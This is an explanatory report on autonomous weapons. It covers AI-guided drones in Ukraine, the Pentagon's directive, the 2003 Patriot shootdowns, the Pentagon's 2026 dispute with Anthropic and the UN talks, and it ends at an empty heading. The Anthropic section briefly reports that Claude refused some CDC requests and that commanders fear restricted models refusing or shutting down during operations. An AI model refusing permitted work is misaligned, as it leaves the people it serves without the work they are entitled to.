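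Russia may have gone further. In May 2025 the Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist Beskrestnov described a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets and doesn't need an operator to authorise the strike, the Institute for the Study of War reports. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. If that is accurate, it is the clearest known case in this war of drones both searching for targets and coordinating with each other, but the evidence is a Ukrainian account of a Russian weapon. Beskrestnov also attributes onboard target recognition to two other Russian models, the Geran Seeker and the Molniya, according to The Strategist.

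Ukraine has made similar claims. Its digital minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mothership" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike aircraft or air defences on its own. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous or effective the system was.

CSIS found only small-scale experiments with larger swarms in early 2025. A video from STM (2025) shows six Kargus detecting a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers, then splitting up so that three dive on each target. The video is an advertisement, but it shows what the company wants to sell. STM had stressed the operator's button in 2021, but by 2025 it was stressing how much the drones could do among themselves.

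### What a strike video can't show

Ukraine's defence ministry insists that a human still makes the decision to strike. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says humans still make the decisions in every system now deployed, especially the choice of target, according to El HuffPost. Yet The New York Times reported that some weapons in Ukraine could already identify targets without human involvement at the end of a flight.

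These statements don't necessarily conflict, because "the decision to strike" can refer to different acts. It might mean that a person looked at a particular truck and approved the attack, or that a commander sent out a drone set to attack trucks on a stretch of road. A person makes a decision in both cases, but in the second nobody looks at the truck before the drone attacks it.

Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* is similarly ambiguous about a Ukrainian interceptor that destroyed a Shahed. The government claims that the system automated 95% of the engagement and left the operator one click, but it is unclear whether the operator clicked after studying a picture or only to start the hunt. The difference matters little when the target is a drone with nobody aboard, but it would matter a great deal if the targets were people.

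Outsiders usually have a video of the impact, often filmed by a second drone. It can show what the attacking drone hit and sometimes whether it missed, but not who selected the target or when the link failed. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information doesn't always show how involved humans were in an attack.

Wreckage provides only part of the evidence needed to establish who chose a target. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research have found AI features in downed Russian drones, which is evidence of what the drones could do. The UN panel's evidence from Libya went little further. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, and the encryption would also hamper a war crimes investigator. To establish who chose a target, an investigator would need the drone's log and a recording of what the operator saw, and the army that flew the drone controls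 both.

### A number for a fence, a judgement for a person

An altitude floor is a number, so anyone with the flight data can check afterwards whether an aircraft stayed above it. Target-recognition software also produces a number, but that number measures how closely an image resembles its training images, not whether a soldier is a lawful target.

Retreating soldiers generally remain lawful targets, but soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight do not. From above, all of them may look like people in uniform moving slowly away from the front. The distinction was relevant in Libya, where the panel described attacks on retreating fighters.

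Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, discusses such cases in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). A camera might detect that a fighter has dropped his rifle, which is a useful sign of surrender. But a badly wounded fighter may be unable to drop his rifle, and a camera may not detect internal injuries. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his land, and members of an armed group may wear ordinary clothes.

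An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a target's value changes during a battle, so a value stored before take-off may be wrong by the time of the attack. Rešlová reprints his arguments too.

Nasu proposes restricting where such weapons operate. If commanders send them only to places where they expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution, most of the difficulty in telling fighters from civilians disappears. For example, suppose software flags 95% of soldiers and 5% of civilians as targets. In a village with 10 soldiers and 100 civilians, it would flag about ten soldiers and five civilians, so about a third of its targets would be civilians. Along a trench with 100 soldiers and one civilian, it would flag about 95 soldiers and probably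 not flag the civilian.

The restriction turns part of the legal judgement back into a boundary on a map, which a geofence can enforce. But a geofence can't keep civilians out of the area, and it needs a reliable position, which the drone may lose if it is jammed. It also doesn't help with surrender. Nasu accepts this, and warns that using a weapon while knowing it can't spare people who surrender may amount to ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids.

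### Would a machine do better than a frightened soldier?

Supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with people in combat, who make many mistakes. Heyns was critical of the weapons but set out their supporters' argument fairly. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first to stay alive. A machine has no life to protect, so it could move closer, look again and fire only if the stranger fired. It might also have better sensors. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into such machines to hold them to the laws of war. Heyns noted that if machines turned out to be more careful, armies might even have a duty to use them, much as some human rights groups want armies to use precision bombs where they have them.

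CSIS's interviews lend this some support. Ukrainian developers say that recognition software relieves tired operators and can spot decoys and camouflage that fool human observers.

The argument fits a robot on patrol better than the drones in Ukraine. A drone that explodes on impact can break off an attack, but it can't wait to be shot at and then return fire. The human alternative is also a pilot watching a screen from a distance, rather than an infantryman in danger at close range. The pilot may be exhausted and under threat from other drones, but doesn't have to kill the person on the screen to survive, and can circle and look again while the link and battery last.

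Machines also fail in their own ways. Kallenborn cites research in which changing a single pixel altered what a program recognised. If one attack drone misread a gesture of surrender, a thousand others with the same software would probably make the same mistake, like Amazon's two drones at the crane.

The hit rates from Ukraine don't settle this dispute, because they measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether the target was lawful. A fair comparison would show pilots and software the same scenes, including surrender, injury and armed civilians, under the same time pressure and with the same poor video. Until someone does this and publishes the results, the claim that machines distinguish lawful targets better than pilots do is a reasonable hope for narrow tasks, such as telling a tank from a tractor, but little more than a hope when the targets are people.

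Heyns thought it might be inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average, because a person should have to deliberate and take responsibility for each death. Nasu replied that soldiers have long killed at a distance without considering each victim, and asked why a selective drone is less humane than artillery that strikes everyone in an area.

The comparison with artillery works well for a drone that follows a chosen target, since gunners also decide what to fire at and can't call the shell back. It works less well for a drone that searches for a target, because a gunner picks the place and time of the attack. According to a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Rešlová reprints, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

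## Human judgement over force: the Pentagon's directive

Since November 2012 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has had a written policy, Directive 3000.09, on weapons that select their own targets. It requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, although many people read it that way, and it could permit weapons that attack when nobody can intervene.

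The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It may soon be replaced, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no sign that the department had published a new version.

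The 2023 revision changed little of substance. Breaking Defense found that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide them, but no major new limits. The outlet reported at the time that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told reporters it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

### Who selects the target

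The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if a human supervises it and can intervene, in which case the directive calls it "operator-supervised".

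Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine would be semi-autonomous under this definition. The 2012 version also said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft must not start selecting new targets if it loses its link. A drone that did so would meet the current definition of an autonomous weapon.

CSIS argues that these definitions miss much of what AI now does in war. Suppose a program combines satellite images and intercepted calls into a list of 200 buildings, and an officer approves each one after ten seconds' thought. Under these definitions, the missile that hits a building is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. CSIS would also treat the software that produced the list as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions, but not replacing them.

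### Tests, senior review and the waiver

Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Developers must retest a weapon after significant changes, including changes a learning system makes to itself. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off.

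These requirements are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement". The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 definition, which covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, and excessive harm to others nearby. Possible causes include jamming, decoys and situations nobody foresaw. Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators remain responsible for using the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war.

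Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

| Weapon | Example | Senior review? |
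|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Drone that follows a truck an operator picked | No |
| Supervised, defending a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against a sudden or mass attack, with objects as its only targets | Gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised, defending drones or other uncrewed vehicles, with objects as its only targets | Interceptor that protects a robot convoy | No |
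| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force against objects | Jammer that finds and disrupts radars | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Drone that searches a road for tanks | Yes, twice |

If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

### One drone under the directive

A small quadcopter with a camera and a warhead is semi-autonomous if an operator marks a truck on the screen and the drone then follows and hits it. If the US Army buys such a drone, it needs testing and a legal review, but the three senior officials don't have to consider it.

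A year later the manufacturer adds a search mode. A commander can now limit the drone to a five-kilometre stretch of road, half an hour and tanks as the only class of target, and the drone attacks the first tank it recognises. The new mode makes it an autonomous weapon, even if the army expects to use the old mode most of the time. The senior officials have to decide whether the commander's choice of road, time and target is an appropriate level of judgement. They can decide that it is, even though nobody will look at the tank before the drone hits it.

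Testers then have to try the drone against decoys, burnt-out tanks and farm machinery. Suppose a jammer blocks its satellite signal and radio link, so that its software can no longer confirm that it is above the right road. The directive requires it to consult an operator or break off, and since it can't reach an operator, it has to break off. A drone that attacked anyway would fail the test, however accurately it recognised the tank.

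The army could also use the drone to ram hostile drones during a mass attack on a base, a use that is exempt from senior review, with a soldier watching who can stop the drone. If a war began before the officials had considered the search mode, the deputy secretary could waive their review. A lawyer would still have to assess the weapon, but it could reach the front without any senior Pentagon official having asked what the commander's judgement consisted of.

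None of these versions legally requires a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

Officials' statements add to the confusion. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That describes current practice, which the department could change without breaching the directive. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, already refers to future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

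### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry reconstructed the decision to fire, and the British Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004.

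The software classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It based this on the jet's flight profile as it descended and on the lack of a reply to the battery's electronic challenge. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers such challenges, but the board thought the Tornado's had probably lost power. The board also found the software's criteria much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq.

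The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. There was a human in the loop, with far more time than a pilot has to respond to a collision warning, but the crew had little information they could use to challenge the software. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited.

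Psychologists call this kind of error automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. People may act on a wrong alert, or overlook a danger because the machine hasn't flagged it. Inattention is one cause, but a crew that has seen the system be right hundreds of times also has good reason to trust it, and doubting a real missile alert could get them killed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed what looked like a ballistic missile, and the crew supervising it received an order to make their launchers ready. They thought of this step as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

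In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. The radars of dozens of batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, five million observations would produce five false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. A crew trained to expect heavy missile attacks would not have guessed that the share was so high.

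The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible. It also called for better identification of friendly aircraft and better sharing of data between batteries. It was puzzled that the department had not fixed the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in exercises for years.

The directive's requirements for clear controls and realistic tests address several of these failures. But a supervised defence like Patriot can qualify for the exemption from senior review because its intended targets are objects, not people. The exemption depends on distinguishing the two, and Patriot's software misclassified crewed jets as missiles.

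### The dispute with Anthropic

The directive governs what the department does, but a supplier can ask for stricter limits in its contract. In 2026, a dispute over such limits between the department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reached two courts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began.

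US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

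The department held that the government, not a contractor, decides how to fight within the law. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The department later argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

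Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that the company knew how its own models fail. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

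Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label excludes a supplier from defence work. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, accusing the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department and of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth issued designations under two laws, so two courts heard the challenges.

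On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier and no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that restricted models might shut down and make operations fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals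 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

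The evidence on whether Claude might fail in an operation is mixed. The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or enforce the contract's limits by technical means. But Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, and that training could lead the model to refuse a task without anyone intervening. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the US public health agency, the CDC. The military version is different, and nothing in the court record indicates that the CDC suspected malice, but a commander could reasonably worry about an unexpected refusal.

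Other AI companies accepted broader terms. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the height of the dispute. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to control each attack, that clause alone may prohibit little. OpenAI also cited other safeguards, including keeping its models in the cloud instead of on weapons. Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Google reportedly agreed to allow any lawful government purpose. Its agreement reportedly includes wording against autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, but doesn't let Google veto the government's decisions.

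The department can argue that the directive makes a contract clause unnecessary, because a weapon that depends on Claude should fail the required tests if Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic believes. Anthropic can argue that the department can waive the senior review and rewrite the directive, but can't change a contract without Anthropic's consent. The president ordered an update to the directive about three months after the negotiations collapsed.

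### Two readings of "appropriate"

The US government defends "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. If a ship's radar detects 20 missiles 15 kilometres away, all flying towards it at 300 metres per second, they will arrive in 50 seconds. A sailor who had to approve each shot would have at most two and a half seconds per missile. In this case, it makes sense for a person to decide in advance when to switch on the automatic defence. A strict rule requiring a human in the loop would endanger the crew, and the Tornado case suggests it might not add much judgement.

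Critics reply that "appropriate" is too flexible a word to set a minimum level of human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The officials who interpret the word work for the department that wants the weapon, and they don't have to publish their reasoning. It is also hard to name a weapon that the phrase alone would forbid. A drone sent to hunt people across a city for a week would probably fail review, but mainly because of the law of war and the limits on time and area.

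The critics are right about the phrase, but the case for flexibility is sound for defences that have only seconds to react. It is much weaker for the drone searching a road for tanks, because its commander usually has time to look at a picture if the link works. An updated directive could treat the two cases differently and require reviewers to record what a person will decide, with what information and in how much time.

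This will matter more as the number of such weapons grows. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). For the battery that shot down the Tornado, the record would have shown that the crew had one minute to decide, saw a missile symbol on a screen and received no reply from a transponder.

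## Writing international rules: the United Nations talks to November 2026

In the early hours of 21 November 2026, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in Geneva to spend two more years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The 1980 convention covers conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. It has separate protocols for mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, and each binds only the states that accept it. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be harder to change than the Pentagon's directive, which the US government can rewrite alone.

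### How one state can block a decision

Governments held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014. In 2016 they decided to set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could become part of a treaty, a political declaration or a guide to good practice. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked through a series of drafts by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

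The CCW takes decisions by consensus. The chair proposes a text and asks whether anyone objects. Silence counts as agreement, so a state can let through a text it dislikes, but a single objection blocks it, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. The threat to object is most powerful at the end of a meeting, when the other states must choose between weaker wording and no agreement. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress.

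The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* points out that all the major military powers belong to the CCW. The consensus rule probably helps keep them there, since they would want to avoid a body that could outvote them on their own weapons. But a state doesn't need a veto to protect itself from a protocol, because it can decline to join. By objecting, it also stops other states from adopting the protocol for themselves within the CCW.

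Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year of the group's work. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states, of which 66 belonged to the CCW. That was just over half of the CCW's 128 members, but the CCW does not decide by vote.

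### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The expert group's last session ended on Friday 4 September 2026. With the text still unfinished that afternoon, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus. (This may be why The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the Saturday.)

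The report's first achievement is a shared description of the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described them as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A few hours before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the final version. According to a United Nations machine transcript, which is not an official record, he made two points that settle many cases.

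First, the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A drone that can search for trucks by itself would therefore stay in the category even if its manufacturer sold it mainly for following trucks that an operator has picked.

The second concerns an exception for weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined that group themselves. Suppose an officer sees six military trucks parked in a yard and sends six drones to destroy them. The exception applies even if the drones divide the trucks among themselves. If the officer instead tells the drones to attack any military truck in the valley, the drones determine which trucks to hit, and the exception doesn't apply.

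Several states had wanted tighter wording. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target and not only the group. The chair's explanation largely meets this concern. Ireland raised the more difficult concern that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. If the six trucks drive off and six others park in the yard, the officer's decision was about trucks that are no longer there. The chair's explanation contains no time limit.

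In a separate dispute, some delegations wanted the description to mention lethal force or death. Panama objected that the laws of war also protect civilians from injury and protect their property, and that "lethal" therefore has no legal basis as a criterion. The compromise kept "lethal" in the name of the weapons and added a paragraph about their effects. New Zealand understood this to mean that a weapon can belong to the category even if a particular attack only injures someone or destroys an object.

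### Prohibitions, restrictions and human judgement

The elements divide autonomous weapons into those states must never use and those they may use under conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes both parts, as they stood in the July draft, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The main prohibition covered weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the laws of war require. For other weapons, the draft called for human judgement and control, tests in realistic and varied conditions, and adequately predictable and reliable functions for identifying and attacking targets.

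The chair then had to find wording that nobody would block. On 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript, he removed a paragraph that Austria described as covering manufacturing and other matters. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Because actual understanding is hard to guarantee, he also replaced a requirement to ensure that people understand the weapons with one to ensure that the weapons can be understood. The new requirement might be met even if a commander had never read the manual.

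The draft under discussion in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. The chair presented the adopted report a week after the session and described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records how governments interpreted the report. Italy noted that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye had stated before the adoption that the text does not require constant direct control and allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand.

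If Türkiye is right, a commander could satisfy the requirement by choosing the road, the half-hour and the class of target, and no human would have to be involved when the drone attacks. That reading is very close to the Pentagon's position, and the United States praised these paragraphs as a critical advance. Panama regretted that the group had dropped practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Without that guidance, two armies could give their operators quite different tasks and both claim to comply.

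France listed four other subjects for further work: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. The first two matter for any weapon whose software changes after approval. The United States also wanted more time on reviews of modified systems, so agreement on that point may be possible.

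The elements are not law, and the group only recommended that the CCW's members endorse them. Türkiye added that "must" in the text only restates duties a state already has under treaties it has joined. The elements are still useful as a record of what Russia, the United States and Austria could all accept, because before September states couldn't agree on what they were discussing.

### What an area limit leaves to the weapon

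Even when nobody approves each target, a commander can restrict what the weapon is able to do. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) reports that the expert group concluded that year that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

A limit on the type of target restricts a system's target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, an organisation that works on weapons law, uses this term for the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. For a tank, the profile might be a certain shape, size and heat pattern. The weapon attacks whatever meets those conditions, which could include a tank whose crew has just abandoned it.

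| Limit | What a person fixes in advance | What the weapon still determines |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The boundary within which it may attack | Which matching objects inside to attack, and in what order |
| Duration | The start and end of the operation | The moment of each attack |
| Type of target | The target profile | Whether a particular object matches it |

A geofence can enforce an area limit. Keeping a delivery drone on the right side of the geofence removes the danger the fence was meant to prevent. But a weapon is most dangerous inside its permitted area, where it could destroy every bus without crossing the boundary.

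The boundary has to apply to the weapon's effects as well as to the aircraft. A drone that is 500 metres inside its area and fires a missile with a range of 2 kilometres could hit something 1.5 kilometres outside. A geofence that checks only the drone's position would not prevent this. The software would have to check the target's position too, which it can measure less accurately than the drone's.

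A time limit addresses Ireland's concern about outdated assessments. Suppose an officer checks a stretch of road and sees no civilian vehicles, and that on average one civilian vehicle an hour turns onto it at random. The chance that at least one has arrived is 8% after five minutes, 39% after half an hour and more than 99% after six hours. If the stretch is twice as long and twice as many vehicles arrive, the chance after half an hour is 63%. Limits on area and duration therefore have to be considered together, and a large area may need a much shorter time limit.

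The ICRC also wants to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The law also allows attacks on ordinary objects while an enemy uses them for military purposes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't become a civilian vehicle like this, so a stored description of it stays valid for longer. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it had disappeared by July. Restoring it would be one of the more practical improvements, because it would remove many of the cases in which a weapon needs current information that it doesn't have.

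### The case for a binding treaty

The ICRC's main concern is that people can't reliably predict or limit the effects of some autonomous weapons. Supporters of national rules can answer that armies already test weapons and must review their legality. Most governments accept that a weapon with uncontrollable effects is illegal, but they disagree about whether each army should judge its own weapons or states should agree on common standards for tests and limits. Austria fears that separate national interpretations will undermine the law, and the vague wording on human control makes that likely.

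The second argument concerns accountability. Under the laws of war, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. Punishing an individual is harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but a drone can't commit a crime.

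Suppose a drone searching for tanks destroys a bus full of civilians. If the commander knew from tests that the drone mistook one bus in fifty for a tank and still sent it to a busy road, a prosecutor might prove recklessness. If the commander had good reason to trust the drone, there may be no crime to prosecute. The programmer may have made the error years earlier, with no idea where the drone would fly. The victims' families could still have a claim against the state, provided they find a court willing to hear it or a government willing to pursue it.

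States opposed to new rules can point out that the same problem arises when an ordinary missile malfunctions, although a missile crew usually knows what it aimed at and the user of a searching weapon may not. Stop Killer Robots told delegates in March that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control of the weapon. The September text was weaker on this subject. The chair reduced one paragraph on accountability to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". A duty to record who set the limits, and what that person knew about the weapon, would help prosecutors without creating a new crime.

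A different argument is based on human dignity. Christof Heyns argued that a person should deliberate before each killing, and his argument would apply even if the weapons never made mistakes. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people can't meaningfully control. The ICRC proposes a similar ban on systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

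In its working paper, the ICRC defends this ban mainly on practical grounds. It can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or people trying to surrender. Practical grounds are probably the better basis for a treaty, because a ban on targeting people would still let a machine choose to destroy a tank with three people inside. That is hard to justify if the objection is to machines making decisions about human life, but easier if the objection is to mistakes, since tanks are easier to identify than soldiers who are still fighting.

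Finally, the weapons may spread. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons targeting people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The ICRC adds that police might use them, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. A treaty can't directly stop an armed group from modifying a commercial drone, but it could reduce the supply of finished weapons and tested software by restricting manufacture and sales. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing, and Armenia regretted that the draft also left out weapons transfers.

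### The case against

Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) names Israel, Russia and the United States among the opponents of a binding instrument, though their positions differ, at least in tone. It suggests that the three may still have shared an interest with the instrument's supporters in agreeing on the elements.

Russia told the other states that the laws of war already apply in full, that it sees no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States has asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. The ICRC replies that a new instrument should do more than restate the law. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, for example, but it doesn't limit how long a weapon may search a road without anyone checking the situation. Each commander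 and government now makes that judgement, but a treaty could at least require them to set a limit.

Others think it is too early to fix definitions. India argues that the technology is changing fast and that rules should keep pace with it without impeding legitimate research or stigmatising new technology. This argument has been somewhat weaker since 4 September, when the same states agreed on a description that doesn't depend on any particular technology. Ireland called it futile to search for a watertight description before negotiations. Negotiators can refine a definition once they know which obligations depend on it, and a treaty can provide for regular reviews.

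Russia also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. If a weapon identifies a radar more accurately than a tired operator does, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. The claim is more plausible for radars and tanks than for people. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would restrict, rather than ban, most autonomous weapons that attack objects, so the possible gain in precision is relevant to how strict those restrictions should be.

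The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not comply. A country that gave up a weapon while its enemy kept it could be worse off, and several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because of the Russian threat. Bangladesh responded in Geneva that arms control has always been a calculation of security, and that states accept limits that protect them better than the weapons do. This is true, but states need some confidence that the other side is keeping to the rules. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to establish whether a drone's software contains a search mode or whether its user switched it on.

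A treaty on autonomous weapons would need to be useful even when some states cheat or stay out. A ban on using them to target people might still be useful then, since an army would lose relatively little if it could still use them against tanks and missiles. A ban on all autonomous weapons probably wouldn't be, especially for a country that faces mass drone attacks and heavy jamming.

### The vote in New York

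The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favour. According to A News, the ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions aren't binding, but the vote showed wide support for the effort among governments.

Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, so the figure of 163 does not represent votes for an immediate ban. In August, fewer still were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Support was lower for more specific commitments, but even the lowest figure included about half of the CCW's members.

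### The Review Conference of November 2026

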